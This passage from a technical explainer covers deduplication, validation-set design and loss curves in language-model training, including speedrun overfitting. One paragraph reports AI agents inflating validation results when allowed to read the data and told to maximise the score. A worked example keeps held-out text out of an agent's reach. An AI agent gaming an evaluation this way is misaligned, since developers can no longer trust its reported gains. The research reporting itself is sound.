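Many near-duplicates have no long passage in common because differing names or dates interrupt the shared text. MinHash finds such pairs by estimating the Jaccard similarity s between their sets of n-grams. This is the number of n-grams that occur in both documents divided by the number that occur in at least one.

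Lee and colleagues' procedure has five steps:

1. Split each document into overlapping runs of five words.
2. Apply 9,000 different hash functions, each of which turns every run into a number that looks random, and keep the smallest number from each function.
3. Divide the 9,000 smallest numbers into 450 groups of 20.
4. Treat two documents as a possible match if all 20 numbers agree in at least one group.
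5. Check each possible match by computing the actual Jaccard similarity and then the edit similarity, which is 1 minus the number of token changes needed to turn one document into the other, divided by the length of the longer one. Both must exceed 0.8.

The smallest numbers are useful because any run in either document is equally likely to receive the smallest number from a given function. The two documents have the same smallest number when that run occurs in both, and the probability of this is s. All 20 numbers in a group therefore agree with probability s^20. The probability that at least one of the 450 groups agrees is:

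match probability = 1 − (1 − s^20)^450

| Jaccard similarity s | Probability that one group agrees, s^20 | Match probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.000037 | 2% |
| 0.7 | 0.00080 | 30% |
| 0.8 | 0.0115 | 99% |

The steep rise between 0.6 and 0.8 lets the program find nearly all pairs above the threshold while ignoring most pairs well below it. The last step then runs its compute-intensive checks on only a tiny fraction of pairs.

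Two documents can have 97.5% of their words in common and still fall below a Jaccard similarity of 0.8. If two 200-word documents differ only in a few isolated words, and no five-word run repeats within either document, each has 196 runs and each changed word breaks five of them. With four changed words, the documents share 176 of 216 different runs, a similarity of 0.81. With five changed words, they share 171 of 221, or 0.77, and the pair fails the final check. Short template pages with several blanks to fill can therefore be missed as duplicates.

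MinHash and suffix arrays often flag the same documents. Of the C4 training documents that MinHash marked for removal, 77% also contained a 50-token match. Suffix arrays find passages copied between otherwise different pages, which MinHash is likely to miss, while MinHash can find pages whose shared text is broken into short pieces.

### Paragraph matching with a Bloom filter

For their benchmark Paloma, Magnusson and colleagues matched whole paragraphs using a Bloom filter, a compact record of which items belong to a set. The filter starts as a long row of zeros. Several hash functions convert each stored paragraph into positions in the row, and the program changes those positions to ones. To check another paragraph, the program computes that paragraph's positions. If any of them still holds a zero, the paragraph is certainly not in the set. If all hold ones, it almost certainly is, although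 other paragraphs may have set the same positions by chance. When developers search for leaks, such a false match only leads them to remove a harmless training document.

Magnusson and colleagues ignored paragraphs that had fewer than 13 tokens or contained only punctuation, spaces and emoji, because these often match by coincidence. They removed any training document with at least one paragraph that matched the held-out text. This catches a page that quotes one paragraph of a held-out article, which a comparison of entire documents would miss, but a single changed character prevents a match. They did not remove documents that matched their held-out code samples, since code consists mostly of short lines that recur in many programs.

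Earlier collections of validation text were less protected against leaks. Magnusson and colleagues report that the Pile's developers removed duplicate documents from only 2 of its 22 domains before splitting it, and that two other benchmarks with many domains had no decontamination.

### Splitting the corpus by cluster

Developers can prevent much leakage by looking for duplicates before they split the corpus. Suppose they skip this step and hold out one document in a thousand at random. A near-duplicate of a held-out document then has about a 99.9% chance of going into the training set and causing a leak.

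Assigning each group of near-duplicates entirely to either the training set or the validation set prevents known copies from appearing in both. Lee and colleagues found such groups by linking every two matching documents and collecting all documents connected by links, directly or through others, into one cluster. Most clusters in C4, about 1.8 million, had just two members, but 280 had more than 5,000, and the largest had 250,933.

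A large cluster shouldn't enter the validation set in full. If the validation set held a thousandth of C4's 360 million documents, or 360,000, the largest cluster would make up about 70% of it, and the average loss would mostly measure how well a model predicts one template. Keeping one member for validation and deleting the rest avoids this. Clusters can also become too broad, because if document A resembles B and B resembles C, all three are grouped together even if A and C have little in common. This matters little for a validation split, since it only removes a few more documents than necessary.

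### Deleting from training or from validation

When text in the training corpus matches text in the validation set, developers usually delete the training copy, as Lee and colleagues and Magnusson and colleagues did. This keeps the validation set the same for every model and removes very little of the training corpus, but developers must choose the validation text before training and search the entire corpus for it.

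Once a model is trained, removing the leaked text from its training data requires repeating the run. Evaluators can instead leave the matching documents out of the validation average, but this changes the kind of text they measure, because widely copied passages disappear and the remaining text is often harder to predict, as the higher perplexities on unique examples in LM1B and RealNews suggest. The deletions also depend on the training corpus, so evaluators comparing two models trained on different corpora should remove every document that matches either corpus and score both models on the rest. *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* used both remedies for its benchmarks, rescoring existing models without the overlapping items and training new models on the filtered corpus.

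Removing every near-duplicate makes a validation set too hard for estimating how well a model compresses future web text. Future pages will also contain familiar templates and copied articles, and a model that has learned a template will predict some of those pages better. But developers mostly use the loss to judge whether a model has learned something more general, and a low loss on a wedding text that already has 61,036 other copies is poor evidence of that. Reporting separate losses for unique and duplicated examples, as Lee and colleagues did, serves both purposes.

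### Altered copies

Exact matching removes a text but can leave altered versions of it in the corpus. Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2026), in *The mosaic memory of large language models*, measured how much these versions contribute to memorisation. They continued the training of four small open models on data that included 100-token passages and altered copies of them. They then tested how reliably each model's token probabilities revealed which passages had been in the data. From this they calculated how many exact copies one altered copy was worth. These are the results for GPT-Neo 1.3B:

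| Altered copy of a 100-token passage | Worth in exact copies |
|---|---|
| One random token inserted between 20-token pieces | 0.83 |
| 10 tokens replaced with plausible alternatives | 0.65 |
| 15 tokens replaced with random ones | 0.43 |
| Paraphrase by GPT-4o | 0.34 |
| Paraphrase by Llama-3-8B | 0.13 |

The paraphrases contributed less to memorisation than copies with 15 random substitutions, even though the substitutions damaged the meaning. GPT-4o's paraphrases also kept more of the original wording than Llama's. In these models, then, memorisation depended mainly on shared tokens and much less on shared meaning. Shilov and colleagues caution that larger models trained from scratch may behave differently.

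Altered copies are common in real corpora. The same researchers examined SlimPajama, a corpus of 627 billion tokens whose builders had already removed near-duplicate documents. They chose 100 passages that each still occurred about 1,000 times and searched 5% of the corpus for variants. They estimated that across the whole corpus, the average passage had about 4,000 further versions within 14 edits and more than 20,000 within 50. One source of these variants was a series of Wikipedia articles on French communes that follow the same pattern. Removing exact 50-token matches would still leave an average of 2,500 versions within 20 edits of each passage. The researchers chose heavily repeated passages, so these counts don't describe typical text.

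Retraining experiments also show that exact matching doesn't remove all leaked text. *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (2025) took passages that a model could complete word for word, removed them from the training data and trained again. With an exact filter, the new model still completed about 40% of them. When the filter also removed approximate matches, it completed about 1%, which suggests that most of the completions after exact filtering came from altered copies. Bordt and Pawelczyk repeated the exact-filter test with 1,000 passages of 50 tokens, and their model completed 74.4%. Many memorised passages were software licences and other boilerplate, which exist in many versions.

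### Paraphrases, translations, synthetic rewrites and code

A search for similar words can find some of the altered text that exact matching misses. Yoneda and colleagues' program matches passages even when words have been replaced by others of related meaning, or when there are small insertions and deletions. They searched FineWeb-Edu for 2,564 items from seven benchmarks. Exact matching flagged 338 of them, or 13.2%, and the program flagged 36 more. On inspection, 29 of the 36 were real leaks. Eighteen differed from the original in details such as a comma, and 11 had the same wording with different numbers. One of these was a problem about finding the larger of two numbers, whose sum was 25 in the benchmark and 139 in the corpus, where the solution followed. The program compares single words, so it doesn't match "U.S." with "United States".

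In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) looked for training items with the same content as a test item, even if the wording differed. They converted the text into embeddings, lists of numbers that are similar for texts of similar meaning, and used a language model to judge the closest pairs. They searched 1% of OLMo 3's pretraining data and all of its post-training data. They found equivalents for every problem in MBPP, a set of short programming tasks, and for 76% of problems from the CodeForces programming contests.

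They then tested how many of these pairs the usual methods would have removed.

| Method | CodeForces pairs removed | MBPP pairs removed |
|---|---|---|
| Shared 13-grams, as for GPT-3 | 6.09% | 0.10% |
| Shared 50-character string, as for GPT-4 | 6.52% | 0.27% |
| MinHash combined with 13-grams | 0.09% | 0.00% |
| All tested methods together | 10.87% | 0.57% |

Code is especially hard to match because two programs can do the same thing with different variable names and structure. One MBPP task is to write a function that flattens a nested list. The reference solution uses a stack, while the version in the training data calls itself, so the two have few lines in common. Software designed to detect copied code removed only 0.21% of the MBPP pairs.

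These equivalents matter more for benchmark scores than for validation loss. Any correct program solves a benchmark task, so a model can benefit from learning the method in another programmer's solution. That solution helps less with validation loss, which depends on predicting the exact tokens in the held-out text. Spiesberger and colleagues found that additional training with equivalents at a realistic rate, about 4 in 10,000 items, raised accuracy on unseen items of a reasoning benchmark by 10 to 11 points. If 5% of the validation tokens had such an equivalent in training, and this lowered the loss on those tokens by 0.2 nats, the average loss would fall by 0.01 nats. The 5% and 0.2 nats are assumptions, since none of these studies measured the effect of equivalents on validation loss.

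A translation may share no n-grams with its original, so string methods can't find it. Multilingual embeddings can, but someone still has to decide which similar pages are translations and which only cover the same topic. Synthetic rewrites, in which a language model rephrases existing pages to produce more training text, pose the same problem on a larger scale. Developers can avoid part of this problem by setting aside the validation documents and their known duplicates before any rewriting begins. This doesn't help if the rewriting model was trained on the held-out pages, because it may reproduce memorized passages from them.

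## Choosing the text to hold out

Developers want held-out text that resembles the training data, but they also want to be sure the model wasn't trained on it, and these aims conflict. Documents set aside from the training corpus resemble it most closely, but they are also the most likely to have copies in the data that remains. A company's internal memos are almost certainly not in the training data, but they may differ so much from web pages that improvement on the memos is weak evidence of improvement on web pages.

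A single loss can't separate these effects. If a model has a loss of 2.8 nats on random web pages and 3.1 on private memos, leakage may have lowered the first number, or the memos may be harder to predict. Careful developers therefore keep several held-out sets and look at where the results differ.

### Random documents and whole websites

The simplest choice is a random sample of documents from the training corpus. The sample has the same mixture of text as the training data, so its loss is the natural one to compare with the training loss. Its weakness is leakage, which removing near-duplicates only partly fixes. If a developer holds out a few of an online shop's 10,000 product pages, the model still learns the shop's menus, returns policy and phrasing from the rest, even if no two pages are similar enough to count as duplicates.

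Holding out whole websites prevents pages from the same site from appearing in both the training and validation sets. A program hashes each site's name and sends all its pages to the validation set if the hash falls within a chosen range. Applying the same rule to next year's crawl keeps each site on the same side of the split. Stories that many sites copy from a news agency still end up in both sets, so the developer must also search for matching text. Sites also differ enormously in size, so without a limit of, say, 20 pages per site, a few large ones could fill the validation set.

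Loss is usually higher on held-out websites than on randomly held-out documents. The gap roughly estimates how much the model gains from training on other pages of the same sites.

### Corpora without an official split

C4 comes with a validation split, but many newer corpora don't. FineWeb is a filtered web corpus of 18.5 trillion tokens, and many small projects use a random sample of about 10 billion, as *Repetition Mismatch* (2026) does. *Writing an LLM from scratch, part 28* (Thomas, 2025) describes downloading that sample to train a model on one home graphics card. The loading software reads all the files, and the user has to divide them into training and validation text.

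Many developers reserve one file of the corpus for validation. *Autoresearch*, a guide to a program by Andrej Karpathy in which an AI agent runs training experiments, describes a web corpus called ClimbMix that comes in 6,542 files. The program always holds out the last one. A reserved file is a random sample only if someone shuffled the documents first, as the corpus builder did here. If the files were in order of crawl date, the last one would contain only the newest pages.

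Two projects can reserve different parts of the same corpus, so "FineWeb validation loss" can mean the loss on different texts. One project's validation text may also be in another's training data. Any given document has about a 0.05% chance of being included if a team trains on a random 10 billion tokens of FineWeb, and a 50% chance if it trains on a random half of the corpus.

The same thing happens between corpora, because C4, FineWeb and RefinedWeb are all filtered versions of Common Crawl. RefinedWeb uses every crawl up to June 2023, including the source of C4, and later crawls often download the same pages again. Nothing in that process excludes the pages in C4's validation split. A model can therefore train on much of that split even if its developers never used C4.

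To keep Paloma's text out of training data, Magnusson and colleagues removed documents containing paragraphs that matched it. This removed 0.010% of C4's documents, 0.733% of RefinedWeb's and 2.753% of those in the Pile, a corpus of 22 kinds of text. A document could match any part of Paloma, so these rates don't show how many matched C4's validation text specifically. The Pile's high rate may also come from its builders' decision to repeat some sources.

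### Standard sets

A standard set lets researchers compare a new model with older ones on the same text. Two of the oldest are the Penn Treebank, made up of *Wall Street Journal* articles from 1989, and WikiText-103, made up of Wikipedia articles. The Penn Treebank is a poor match for current models because it replaces uncommon words with an "unknown" marker, which ordinary text doesn't contain. It is also small, with fewer than 96,000 tokens in each split of Paloma's version.

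WikiText-103 is taken from Wikipedia, which is in most pretraining corpora. Even a corpus built only from Common Crawl probably contains many of the articles, because other sites copy them. WikiText-103 is a fair test only if the developers have removed the articles and their copies from the training data. Results labeled "WikiText-103" may also come from different text. Paloma's validation split has about 266,000 tokens, while *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (Bertran, Roth and Wu, 2026) uses its own split of 5 million.

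C4's validation split is good for measuring how well a model predicts ordinary English web text, though C4's filters removed code and much else. The Pile covers more kinds of text, including papers, books and code. But later corpora draw on many of the same sources, so the Pile's validation text is more likely than C4's to have leaked into a model's training data.

### Recent text and private text

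Text written after the training data was collected can't have been in it. But a new page may quote an old speech, reuse a template or repeat an old news report, so developers should still check new pages against the training data. They should also apply the same filters to both, or a difference in loss may come from advertisements and menus that the filters would have removed.

Recent text may be harder because it mentions new people and events. An older model can help estimate this effect. Suppose a new model has a loss of 2.80 nats on pages from its training period and 2.90 on later ones, a gap of 0.10. An older model, trained before either group of pages existed, has losses of 3.00 and 3.05. The later pages are about 0.05 nats harder in themselves, and the other 0.05 comes from leakage or from the new model's familiarity with its own period. The estimate assumes that the later pages are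 harder by the same amount for both models.

Private text, such as OpenAI's sample of its own code, protects well against leakage as long as it stays private and out of training. It is also useful to a company that wants its models to handle that kind of text. But outsiders can't check the result, and one company's code reflects a small group of authors with shared habits. Private code can also contain passages copied from public projects.

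### Why a corpus's own validation set can't rank corpora

Suppose a team wants to know which of two corpora, A and B, produces the better model. It trains one model on each corpus and scores both models on validation text from each. The losses below are invented.

| | Validation text from A | Validation text from B |
|---|---|---|
| Model trained on A | 2.80 | 3.00 |
| Model trained on B | 2.95 | 2.85 |

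Each model has the lower loss on text from its own corpus. If the team had used only A's validation text, it would have concluded that A was better, even though the result mostly reflects similarity between training and validation text. Scoring each model only on its own corpus is also unreliable, because a builder could lower that loss by filtering a corpus until only repetitive, easily predicted pages were left.

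Filtering causes a related problem. If corpus B is corpus A with the spam removed, a model trained on B will be worse at predicting spam than one trained on A. Its loss will therefore be higher on the spam in A's validation text, though few developers would count this against B.

Validation text from a third source avoids testing either corpus on its own text, but it still favours the corpus it resembles more. Developers can also compare corpora by how well the trained models perform on tasks. NanoChat, Karpathy's small training project, measures how long a model takes to reach a set score on the CORE group of tasks. *AutoData* (2026) reports that switching from FineWeb-Edu, an educational selection from FineWeb, to ClimbMix shortened that time by roughly 27%. This comparison doesn't depend on validation text from either corpus, although the choice of tasks also favours some kinds of training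 data.

### Paloma's many domains

In 2023 Magnusson and colleagues released Paloma to show what a single average hides. Its 546 domains come from 16 sources:

| Group | Sources | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Standard sets | 7 | C4, WikiText-103, RefinedWeb, RedPajama |
| Sets with many narrow domains | 5 | academic fields, 100 subreddits, 100 programming languages |
| Dialects | 1 | tweets in African-American and White-aligned English |
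| Fringe communities | 3 | Gab, 4chan, masculinist forums |

The researchers trained six models, each with 1 billion parameters, on about 150 billion tokens. The models differed only in their corpus. Three used text from Common Crawl alone (C4, RefinedWeb and the English part of mC4), and three used corpora that also contained other sources (Dolma, the Pile and RedPajama).

The models trained only on Common Crawl did extremely poorly in some domains. The C4 model had a perplexity of 391,171 (a loss of 12.9 nats) on scientific papers from arXiv as they appear in RedPajama, but a perplexity of 14 (2.6 nats) on peS2o, the academic papers in Dolma. The tokenizer has about 50,000 tokens, so guessing uniformly would give a loss of about 10.8 nats. The C4 model did worse than that on the arXiv text, which is possible only if it was often confident and wrong.

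The cause was probably the format of the text. RedPajama's arXiv papers contain large amounts of LaTeX, the markup code many scientists write in. C4's filters had removed most code, so the model had trained on almost nothing like it. The RefinedWeb and mC4 models failed similarly on Max, a programming language for music, with perplexities of 21,652 and 1,409. Magnusson and colleagues suggest that a corpus with one source and one set of filters can lack some kinds of text completely. A validation sample from the same corpus would lack them too, so it couldn't reveal the gap.

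The method of averaging determines how visible such a failure is. RedPajama has seven domains in Paloma. If the C4 model had a perplexity of 15 on each of the other six, the average of the seven perplexities would be about 55,900. Averaging the losses in nats with equal weights, then converting the result to perplexity, would give about 64. Both are poor summaries of a model that does well in six domains and fails in the seventh.

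Paloma also shows how much a ranking of corpora depends on the validation text. Magnusson and colleagues ranked the six models by their loss on each source and compared each ranking with scores on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most sensible ending for a short passage. The rank correlation was 0.94 for the loss on RedPajama and −0.77 for the loss on C4. Given these values, the correlation between the two loss rankings can't be higher than about −0.5, so RedPajama and C4 put the same six models in largely opposite orders.

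The average over all of Paloma isn't neutral either. The models trained only on Common Crawl did worse on this average, but most of Paloma's domains come from other sources, and academic papers from a single source make up 27% of its tokens.

Differences in perplexity between domains also need careful interpretation. The models had high perplexity on Gab, where posts are short, and lower perplexity on 4chan, where the documents are long threads. Magnusson and colleagues attribute this mainly to the amount of context rather than the models' familiarity with either community. Comparing two models on the same domain avoids this problem.

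### Sets in use in 2026

In *Cracks in the Foundation*, Bertsch, Soldaini and colleagues (2026) trained 26 models of 7 to 8 billion parameters with small differences in design and measured their losses on 11 samples from Paloma, to test whether these losses predicted how well the models would later handle long documents. Loss on WikiText was the best predictor, but it explained only 39% of the variation. Losses on the samples of code and academic papers explained between 1% and 20%. Including many domains therefore doesn't guarantee that any of them covers the ability a developer cares about.

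Small-scale research on training methods usually holds out a fixed part of FineWeb, which OpenAI also used to rank entries in its 2026 contest. Karpathy's projects use ClimbMix in a similar way. For languages other than English, *Reactive Optimizers* (Bai, Liang and colleagues, 2026) scores models on FLORES-200, a set of sentences translated into about 200 languages. It reports bits per sentence, which serves the same purpose as bits per byte.

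### The NanoGPT speedrun and repeated selection

The NanoGPT speedrun is a public race to train a small language model as fast as possible. Contestants submit code that trains a model from scratch on eight H100 graphics processors until its loss on FineWeb validation text is at most 3.28 nats. Jordan, Bernstein and colleagues (2024) define that text in *Modded-NanoGPT* as the first 10,485,760 tokens of the validation set. The target is the loss that Karpathy's reproduction of GPT-2 reached in 45 minutes.

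By March 2026, 36 contributors had set 77 records and cut the time to 1.43 minutes, according to METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems. A post on Backlist (2026) reported a further cut in June, from 79.7 to 77.34 seconds. The model never trains on the validation text, and the rules forbid changing it. But every record still depends on that text, because contestants keep only the changes that lower the loss on it.

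Each change to a training program has a general effect on the loss, which would appear on any FineWeb text, and a smaller effect specific to the documents in the validation set. A contestant sees only the sum of the two. Among many changes with no general effect, a few will lower the validation loss by luck, and the contestant keeps those. Repeated selection of this kind gradually overfits the program's design to the validation set, even though the weights are never trained on it.

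A simple calculation shows how large the effect could be. Suppose none of the changes helps or hurts in general, and each one shifts the loss on a single token by a random amount with mean zero and a standard deviation of 0.5 nats. If the held-out set has T tokens and they are independent, the shift in the average loss has a standard deviation of 0.5/√T nats. The table gives the expected apparent gain, in nats, from the best of N changes.

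| Changes tried, N | T = 100,000 | T = 1 million | T = 10.5 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.0024 | 0.0008 | 0.0002 |
| 1,000 | 0.0051 | 0.0016 | 0.0005 |
| 10,000 | 0.0061 | 0.0019 | 0.0006 |

Trying a thousand times as many changes raises the false gain only about 2.5 times, while making the validation set a hundred times as large cuts it to a tenth, so a large validation set is good protection. The true figures are probably higher than these, because losses on tokens in the same document tend to shift together. A contestant can also accumulate false gains by keeping one lucky change after another.

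The loss also varies slightly between runs of the same program because the starting weights and other details are random, so a contestant could run it many times and submit the luckiest result. The speedrun's rules require enough runs to show, at a significance level of 0.01, that the average loss is at or below 3.28. If single runs vary with a standard deviation of 0.002 nats, for example, 16 runs must average about 3.2787 or less.

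The organisers waived this test for records that only made the code faster. A contestant's later tests showed that records 23 and 24, and probably 22 and 25, averaged 3.281. Keller Jordan, who runs the race, attributed the excess to a change he had made earlier and let the records stand.

More runs don't reduce the chance that a program happens to do well on this particular text, because every run is scored on the same tokens. The test also allows some false positives. If a thousand programs had a true average loss of exactly 3.28, about ten would pass.

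AI agents have made it easy to try that many programs. *Progress over Points* (Jin, Hendryx and Nath, 2025) used a language model to generate about 900 versions of the speedrun code. Its system fixed the validation text and the loss function when each version ran, so no version could win by changing the measurement. The agents in Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) made about 10,000 runs in a form of the race that counts training steps instead of minutes. They reached the target in 2,930 steps, compared with 2,990 for the best human entry.

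The agents kept adding components and rarely tried removing any. When Prime Intellect had them remove one component at a time, the best program improved by about 20 steps, because some components were harmful. Some of these may have seemed helpful by luck, and others may have become harmful after later changes. In its own contest, OpenAI found that many entries were small changes to existing top scorers. This spread good ideas but also concentrated many trials on a few designs.

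### How much overfitting occurs in practice

Theory allows for much more overfitting to a validation set than researchers usually find. Bertran and colleagues attribute this gap to how little information passes from the validation set to the final design. In one of their experiments, an AI agent trained models and was told only whether each was better than the best so far, so the validation set could influence its final choice only through a list of yes-or-no answers.

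If the agent may submit T models, there are N = C(T−1, j−1) possible lists up to the j-th improvement, because the first model always counts as an improvement. A validation set that is accurate for every model these lists could produce must be accurate for the one the agent chose. For a measure between 0 and 1, such as the error rate, the difference between the validation result and the true value is then at most

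√(ln(2N/δ) / 2n)

where n is the number of validation examples and δ is the accepted chance that the limit fails. With 50 submissions, 5,000 examples and a total failure chance of 5% spread over seven improvements, the limit is 2.4 percentage points at the first improvement and 4.7 at the seventh, when there are about 14 million possible lists. The formula doesn't apply directly to a loss in nats, which has no upper limit, but the reasoning is similar. Agents with yes-or-no answers did as well as agents that saw exact scores, or better.

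The researchers also tested how much information a successful design contains. An agent developed a language model with about 30 non-default choices, and another program summarised those choices in a short prompt. New agents given only this prompt and the training data matched the original model's loss on separate text even when the prompt was 16 tokens long, but they performed far worse when it was 8. A 16-token prompt can specify an optimizer and a batch size, but it is too short to describe the peculiarities of millions of validation tokens.

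Agents overfit to the validation data far more when they could read it and were told to maximise the validation score at all costs than when they could see only scores. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, across several kinds of task, the validation result was more than 10% better than the result on separate data. These gains disappeared when new agents worked from short prompts.

In 126 experiments on one validation file, the agent in Karpathy's autoresearch lowered the loss from 0.9979 to 0.9697 bits per byte. According to *Karpathy Autoresearch Explained*, the changes it found in a 12-layer model later helped to cut the time needed to train a 24-layer model to a target task score, from 2.02 to 1.80 hours. Since the target was a task score, the changes can't all have been specific to the validation file.

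Speedrun methods may depend more on the speedrun's conditions than on its validation text. The model is tiny, the run is short, and all the text is English. Bai and colleagues tested five optimizer settings from the speedrun's leaderboard, with natural adjustments, on Chinese, Thai and Kyrgyz text and with a quarter of the batch size. An AI agent that adjusted the optimizer during training matched or beat the best of the five in every case. Its gains were smaller on the speedrun task than on their other tasks, such as image generation, which used about 8 to 120 times as many training updates. They link this to the speedrun's short runs and heavily tuned settings. They ran most experiments only once.

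Some speedrun methods do transfer to large models. Contestants developed the optimizer Muon for the speedrun, and it was later used to train GLM-4.5 and Kimi K2. Jordan and colleagues concede that other tricks, such as limiting the size of the model's output scores, probably won't work at scale.

Test text, or any second held-out set that developers rarely score, shows how much of a gain is real, because lucky effects on the first set don't carry over to new documents. If a change lowers the loss by 0.005 nats on the first set and 0.001 on the second, 0.001 is the better estimate. The second set also becomes less reliable if developers use it to choose between changes, but this happens slowly if they rarely do so. A second sample of FineWeb would reveal adaptation to particular documents, but detecting adaptation to the conditions of the race requires testing other languages, domains or model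 sizes.

### Ageing

A fixed validation set becomes less useful as the web changes, even if developers never overuse it. A model trained mainly on recent pages may predict the wrong name after "the prime minister" in an article from 2019, which raises its loss although it predicts current text well. An old set therefore slightly favours models trained on old text, and it contains nothing about recent events, products or programming tools.

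A published set can also leak after its release. People copy it into public repositories and quote it in articles, and a later crawl collects those pages. Some developers may train on it deliberately. Anyone could download the validation text for OpenAI's contest, so the contest needed a rule against training on validation tokens before scoring them, which CodeSOTA explains in its guide for contestants. Recent text stays unseen for the shortest time. Pages from November 2026 are new to a model whose data ends in October, but the next model's corpus may include them.

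Magnusson and colleagues point out that a validation set is easy to replace because it requires only new text, not new questions or answers. But losses on the old and new sets aren't comparable. Developers can estimate the difference by scoring the same model on both. If that model has a loss of 0.900 bits per byte on the old set and 0.930 on the new one, the new text is 0.030 bits per byte harder for it. A later model with a loss of 0.910 on the new set would then have about 0.880 on the old one. This estimate is less reliable if the two models were trained on text from different years, so it is better to keep the old models and score them on the new set.

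### A worked choice for a small team

Suppose a team is training a model with 1 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens from a corpus like FineWeb, with pages up to mid-2026. It wants to compare optimizers and model designs, and an AI agent will run many of the experiments. The team could use these sets:

| Held-out text | Tokens | When to score it | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random documents | 1 million | every 2 billion training tokens | comparison with the training loss |
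| Unseen websites, first group | 10 million | every 2 billion training tokens | choosing between designs |
| Unseen websites, second group | 10 million | before a major decision | checking that gains are real |
| Pages from the newest crawl | 2 million | at the end of a run | detecting leakage and drift |
| Ten domains, such as code, papers and forums | 1 million | at the end of a run | finding gaps in the corpus |

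Before training, the team should group near-duplicates in its own corpus and then choose all the held-out text that will come from that corpus. Holding out one website in 2,500 gives about 40 million tokens, which is enough for both groups even after limiting the number of pages per site. No website should be in both groups. The team then removes from the training data any document that matches the held-out text, including the new pages and the ten domains.

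Scoring the first two sets would add roughly 0.2% to the compute of the run. Together they have 11 million tokens, and the team would score them 50 times in a run, or 550 million tokens in total. Scoring a token takes about a third of the compute of training on it.

Suppose the agent tries 200 changes, and the best one lowers the loss on the first group of websites by 0.006 nats. If the gain on the second group is 0.005, the team can accept the change. If the gain is only 0.001, most of the original gain was luck. If the loss falls on both groups but rises by 0.05 on code, the team has to decide how much code matters for its model. The team should keep the second group on a machine that the agent can't read, and only a person should start an evaluation on it.

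These sets aren't enough if the team also wants to compare two ways of filtering its corpus. Both groups of websites have already passed through one of the filters, which favors the model trained on that filter's output. The team should apply each filter separately to the raw pages of the held-out websites and score both models on both versions. If each model has the lower loss on the version made with its own filter, the team needs the ten domains or a set of tasks to decide between the filters.

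## Reading training and validation curves during a run

### Training loss on new text

A training program computes a loss on every batch, the group of sequences it uses for one update of the weights. In a run that goes through its corpus only once, this training loss already estimates the loss on unseen text, because the model has not yet trained on the batch when the program scores it. If the developers shuffled the documents, the batch is also a random sample of the corpus, so its expected loss is the same as that of any other unseen sample. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (Muennighoff et al., 2023) reports that the Chinchilla scaling law study used training loss as its main measure.

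To use training loss as an estimate of the loss on unseen text, the program has to score each batch before updating the model on it. Bordt and Pawelczyk found that a model's loss on a batch drops once it has trained on that batch, so a score taken after the update would be too low. Near-copies of earlier documents also make the estimate too low. The estimate is too high if the developers deliberately make training harder. In *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) replaced up to 30% of the input tokens with random ones during training but not during validation. Such a method can keep training loss above validation loss even though nothing is wrong.

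Training loss is noisy from one batch to the next, with a standard deviation of about 0.014 nats if batches of a million tokens vary as much as Paloma's samples of C4. Averaging over 100 batches cuts this to a tenth, but the average then describes the model as it was about 50 steps earlier. Muennighoff and colleagues smoothed their training curves so heavily that they lag by about 1,000 steps. If the loss is falling by 0.01 nats per thousand steps, a curve with that lag is 0.01 nats too high.

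### What a fixed held-out set adds

Once a model starts repeating its training corpus, the training loss no longer measures how well it predicts new text. Muennighoff and colleagues found that models trained on fewer unique tokens for more passes had lower training loss but higher validation loss. A held-out set also stays the same when developers change the data mixture, so they can use it to compare runs trained on different text.

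Training loss can even rank two runs in the wrong order. In *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining*, Min (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on repeated passes over the same 1 billion tokens, with batches of either 64 or 512 sequences. Later in training, the larger batches gave lower training loss but higher validation loss. The best validation loss was 2.977 nats with 64 sequences and 3.124 with 512.

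The held-out set must be large enough, and the same text should be used for every measurement. Muennighoff and colleagues scored their 8.7-billion-parameter models on only 2.1 million tokens at a time, using different tokens each time, and think this probably caused some of the spikes in their validation curves. Min used the same 100 million tokens throughout.

The gap between the curves is the validation loss minus the training loss. Suppose the validation loss is 2.75 nats and the training loss is 2.60. The model may have memorised training text, or the validation text may be harder. To find out which, developers can measure the model's loss on documents from the training corpus that it hasn't trained on yet or that they set aside. A loss near 2.75 on these documents points to memorisation, and a loss near 2.60 means that the validation text is harder.

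### The usual curve and the learning rate

An untrained model's loss is about ln V nats per token, where V is the vocabulary size, or about 11.5 for OLMo 2. The loss falls steeply while the model learns which tokens are common and which often follow each other, then declines more and more slowly. Near the end it often drops faster again, because developers lower the learning rate, which sets the size of each update.

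Large updates move the weights quickly, but every update also reflects the peculiarities of its batch, so the weights keep jumping around a good setting. With smaller updates, these errors average out. Bu, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Universal scaling law*, describe the curve with a formula from optimisation theory. Simplified, it is:

loss ≈ floor + a / (sum of learning rates so far) + b × (current learning rate)

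The middle term shrinks throughout the run, while the last one disappears only when the learning rate goes to zero. The table uses invented values, with a floor of 2.50, a = 0.08 and b = 0.10. Run A keeps its learning rate at 1 for 80% of its length and then lowers it steadily to zero. Run B follows the same schedule over half the length.

| Checkpoint | Tokens, as a share of run A | Sum of learning rates | Current learning rate | Loss |
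|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, midway | 40% | 0.40 | 1 | 2.80 |
| A, before the decay | 80% | 0.80 | 1 | 2.70 |
| A, finished | 100% | 0.90 | 0 | 2.59 |
| B, finished | 50% | 0.45 | 0 | 2.68 |

Run B's finished model has a lower loss than run A's checkpoint at 80%, although A has trained on 60% more text by then and will finish 0.09 nats lower than B. Checkpoints are therefore comparable only at the same point in the learning rate schedule. Chen and colleagues compared their methods while the learning rate was constant and skipped the decay to save compute. To compare an unfinished run with a finished model, developers can copy the checkpoint and lower the learning rate on the copy while the main run continues.

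Even when runs are compared at the same step, their ranking can change later. Developers sometimes choose a setting by starting several runs and continuing the one with the lowest loss so far. *Scaling with Collapse* (Bergsma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested this method on weight decay. It worked early on for a 3.3-billion-parameter model but failed for a 1.7-billion-parameter model, because the settings that reduce the loss fastest at first aren't always the best at the end.

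### Spikes in both curves

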